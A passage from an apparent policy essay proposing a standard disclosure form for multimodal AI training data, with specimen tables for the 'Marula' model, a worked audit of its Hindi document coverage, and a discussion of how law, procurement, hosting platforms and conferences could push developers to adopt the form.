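The company in Nairobi would learn from this table that Marula trained the model on 10 billion tokens of Swahili, counting repeats, but on no Swahili post-training examples. The company would therefore test early whether the model answers Swahili questions in Swahili.

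The second part covers where the pictures were taken. Two people judged each of 2,000 random images.

| Region | Share of images | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and North America | 34% | 32–36% |
| East Asia | 14% | 13–16% |
| South Asia | 4.0% | 3.2–5.0% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.0% | 0.6–1.5% |
| Other regions | 9% | 8–10% |
| Unknown, or the two people disagreed | 38% | 36–40% |

Numbers like these could make culture look more measurable than it is. A photograph of a Nigerian wedding in London counts as European here, and a tourist's picture of Nairobi counts as African. The form should therefore use the heading "where the picture was taken" and avoid the word "culture". It should also keep to broad regions unless the sample is much larger. If one of the 2,000 images came from Bhutan, the estimate would be 0.05%, but the true share could plausibly be from 0.01% to 0.3%. The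 large "unknown" row is useful because it keeps readers from treating the other rows as complete.

The remaining fields are short. A full form would give the breakdowns for all 87 languages, but the specimen gives them only for Hindi and Swahili.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Carried over | Text pre-training data is the same as for Marula-VL 1, and the old figures still apply |
| Changed | Images with Hindi text rose from 0.4 million to 4.0 million; speech is new |
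| Parts from other developers | Vision encoder; its developer has published no data summary |
| Source of Hindi text in images | 3.6 million drawn by software, 0.4 million photographed or scanned |
| Distinct text | 60 billion tokens of Hindi, 2 billion of Swahili |
| Generator models | Marula Caption 1 wrote English captions for 420 million images; Marula 2 drafted 1.8 million post-training answers |
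| Text labels | Classifier run on whole documents; 97 of 100 checked labels were right for Hindi, 78 of 100 for Swahili |
| Labels for text in images | Character recognition, then a classifier; 410 of 500 photographs and scans labelled Hindi were right |
| Missed text | People found text in 40 of 1,000 images where the software had found none |
| Speech labels | Classifier run on 30-second segments; 92 of 100 right for Hindi, 85 of 100 for Swahili |
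| Overlap with tests | Marula removed images that matched any of 42 named tests |

### Answering a question about Hindi documents

Suppose an insurer in Lucknow, whose customers photograph claim forms filled in by hand, asks an auditor whether the model learned to read Hindi from real documents.

The auditor starts with the 200 million images that contain text, because the 4.8% share covers only text tokens. Hindi accounts for 2.0% of these images, or 4 million, but software drew 3.6 million of those and only 400,000 are photographs and scans. The earlier release already had 400,000 Hindi images, so the whole tenfold increase probably came from drawn images. About 82% of the photographs and scans have the right label, so roughly 314,000 to 340,000 are in Hindi. Many of the others could be in Marathi or Nepali, which use the same script.

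Text drawn by software can be much easier for models to read than real print. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, Singh (2026) tested ten systems on Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. On clean sentences drawn by software, all ten scored between 91 and 98 out of 100 for matching the correct characters and words. On 300 real scans, they scored from 10 to 86. Qwen3-VL-8B was the best open model, but it fell from 95.9 to 75.2. Artificial blur had hardly affected it, so damaging the clean images would not have predicted the drop. Strong English results did not predict performance on the scans either. olmOCR-7B, which was built to read documents, scored only 40.5 on them.

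The scans contained single words and short phrases of typeset Sanskrit, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar language and the lack of context. Singh also tested finished models without comparing their training data. Qwen3-VL did fairly well even though most of the examples Alibaba added for new languages were synthetic. A high share of synthetic images is therefore a reason to test on real ones, but doesn't by itself predict that the model will fail.

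The public form doesn't separate documents from shop signs, so the auditor needs access to the samples and looks at the 410 correctly labelled Hindi images. Suppose 41 show pages of documents and five of those show handwriting. Scaled up to the 400,000 photographs and scans, that is about 33,000 document pages, with between 1,700 and 9,300 showing handwriting. The auditor can tell the insurer that the model was trained on very little material like the insurer's forms.

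The insurer should still run a test. *IndicVisionBench* (2025) includes 876 document images in ten Indian languages, an average of fewer than 90 per language. Testing on a few hundred of the insurer's own forms would be more useful.

The auditor's samples still leave some uncertainty. The software missed text in about 16 million images, or 4% of the 400 million it had marked as having none. If 2% of those 16 million contained Hindi, there would be 320,000 more real Hindi images, almost doubling the number. Nobody knows what Hindi the borrowed vision encoder learned from. The auditor also can't be sure how the model will behave from the data alone, since a developer can compensate for scarce data in training. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Finally, the auditor has to confirm that the samples came from the corpus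 used in training.

### How to get developers to use it

Publicity alone is unlikely to be enough. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid the lowest ranks of their index but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Law, public procurement, hosting platforms and academic publishers could each add pressure, though on different parts of the standard.

Only the law can force a company to open its full corpus. The EU already has a compulsory disclosure template, which the European Commission calls a "common minimal baseline", and the Commission could add language shares at the next revision. But a legal duty does little without inspections. Shen and colleagues give the example of American food labels. When the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, the agency obtained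 only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Checking a training corpus takes rarer skills than testing food, and few agencies have them.

Stricter laws could also lead companies to withhold models. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and its terms for Llama 4 don't let people or companies based there use the model directly. MiniMax, by contrast, published a summary to support its European customers. Fixed fields might reduce the uncertainty Meta complained about, and a table of languages is a small requirement for access to a large market. Full access for regulators is a bigger demand, and some companies might leave over it. Lawmakers should at least apply the same rules to closed models, because otherwise a developer could avoid them by keeping its weights private.

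Governments can also ask for more disclosure as customers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, has a questionnaire for AI vendors with 23 open-ended questions. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed questionnaires. On training data, 22 got the lowest of three scores and ten got the middle one. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Several vendors saw the questionnaire as a way to attract customers, partly because the coalition publishes the answers in a searchable registry. Fields for percentages and error rates would leave less room for advertising, and a contract could make the answers binding and give the buyer's auditor access to samples.

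Procurement is weaker with open-weight models, because a city that downloads one for free signs no contract with its developer. A city that buys a chatbot built on Qwen has a contract only with the vendor, which may know no more about Alibaba's data than the city does. Kuehnert and colleagues found vendors shifting responsibility to third parties in this way. Buyers can ask for standard security certificates, but Kuehnert and colleagues found no comparable scheme for model behaviour or bias. The auditor level depends on accreditation that somebody would have to set up. The buyer or regulator, not the developer, should choose the auditor.

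Hosting platforms could introduce the public form fastest. Hugging Face already has machine-readable fields for languages and datasets, and it could add each one's share of the training data and let users search by it. Requiring the form for the 1.5% of repositories that receive 99.2% of downloads would cover almost everything people use, and adapted models could inherit their base model's form. The site can also attach conditions to a download, which Xu and colleagues do for Apertus to record users' agreement to the rules and send them updates. A platform could refuse to promote a popular model until its developer had completed the form. But it couldn't easily verify the answers, and a company that disliked the requirement could move its files to ModelScope or its own website.

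Conferences and journals have less power over companies. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, already requires machine-readable Croissant files for new datasets and could require a similar form for new models. But Alibaba and Google can publish their technical reports without a conference, so the rule would mostly affect academics, who tend to disclose more already. It would be fairer to ask everyone who uses a model in a paper to cite its form or state that none exists. So many papers now use only open-weight models that these statements would quickly show which developers' missing disclosures affect the most research.

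The platforms are the best place to start, because they could make the public form normal within months and show which fields developers struggle to fill in. The European Commission could then make the workable fields compulsory when it revises its template. Meanwhile, public buyers could pay for the first independent audits, which would give regulators some evidence on whether they need access to the full data.
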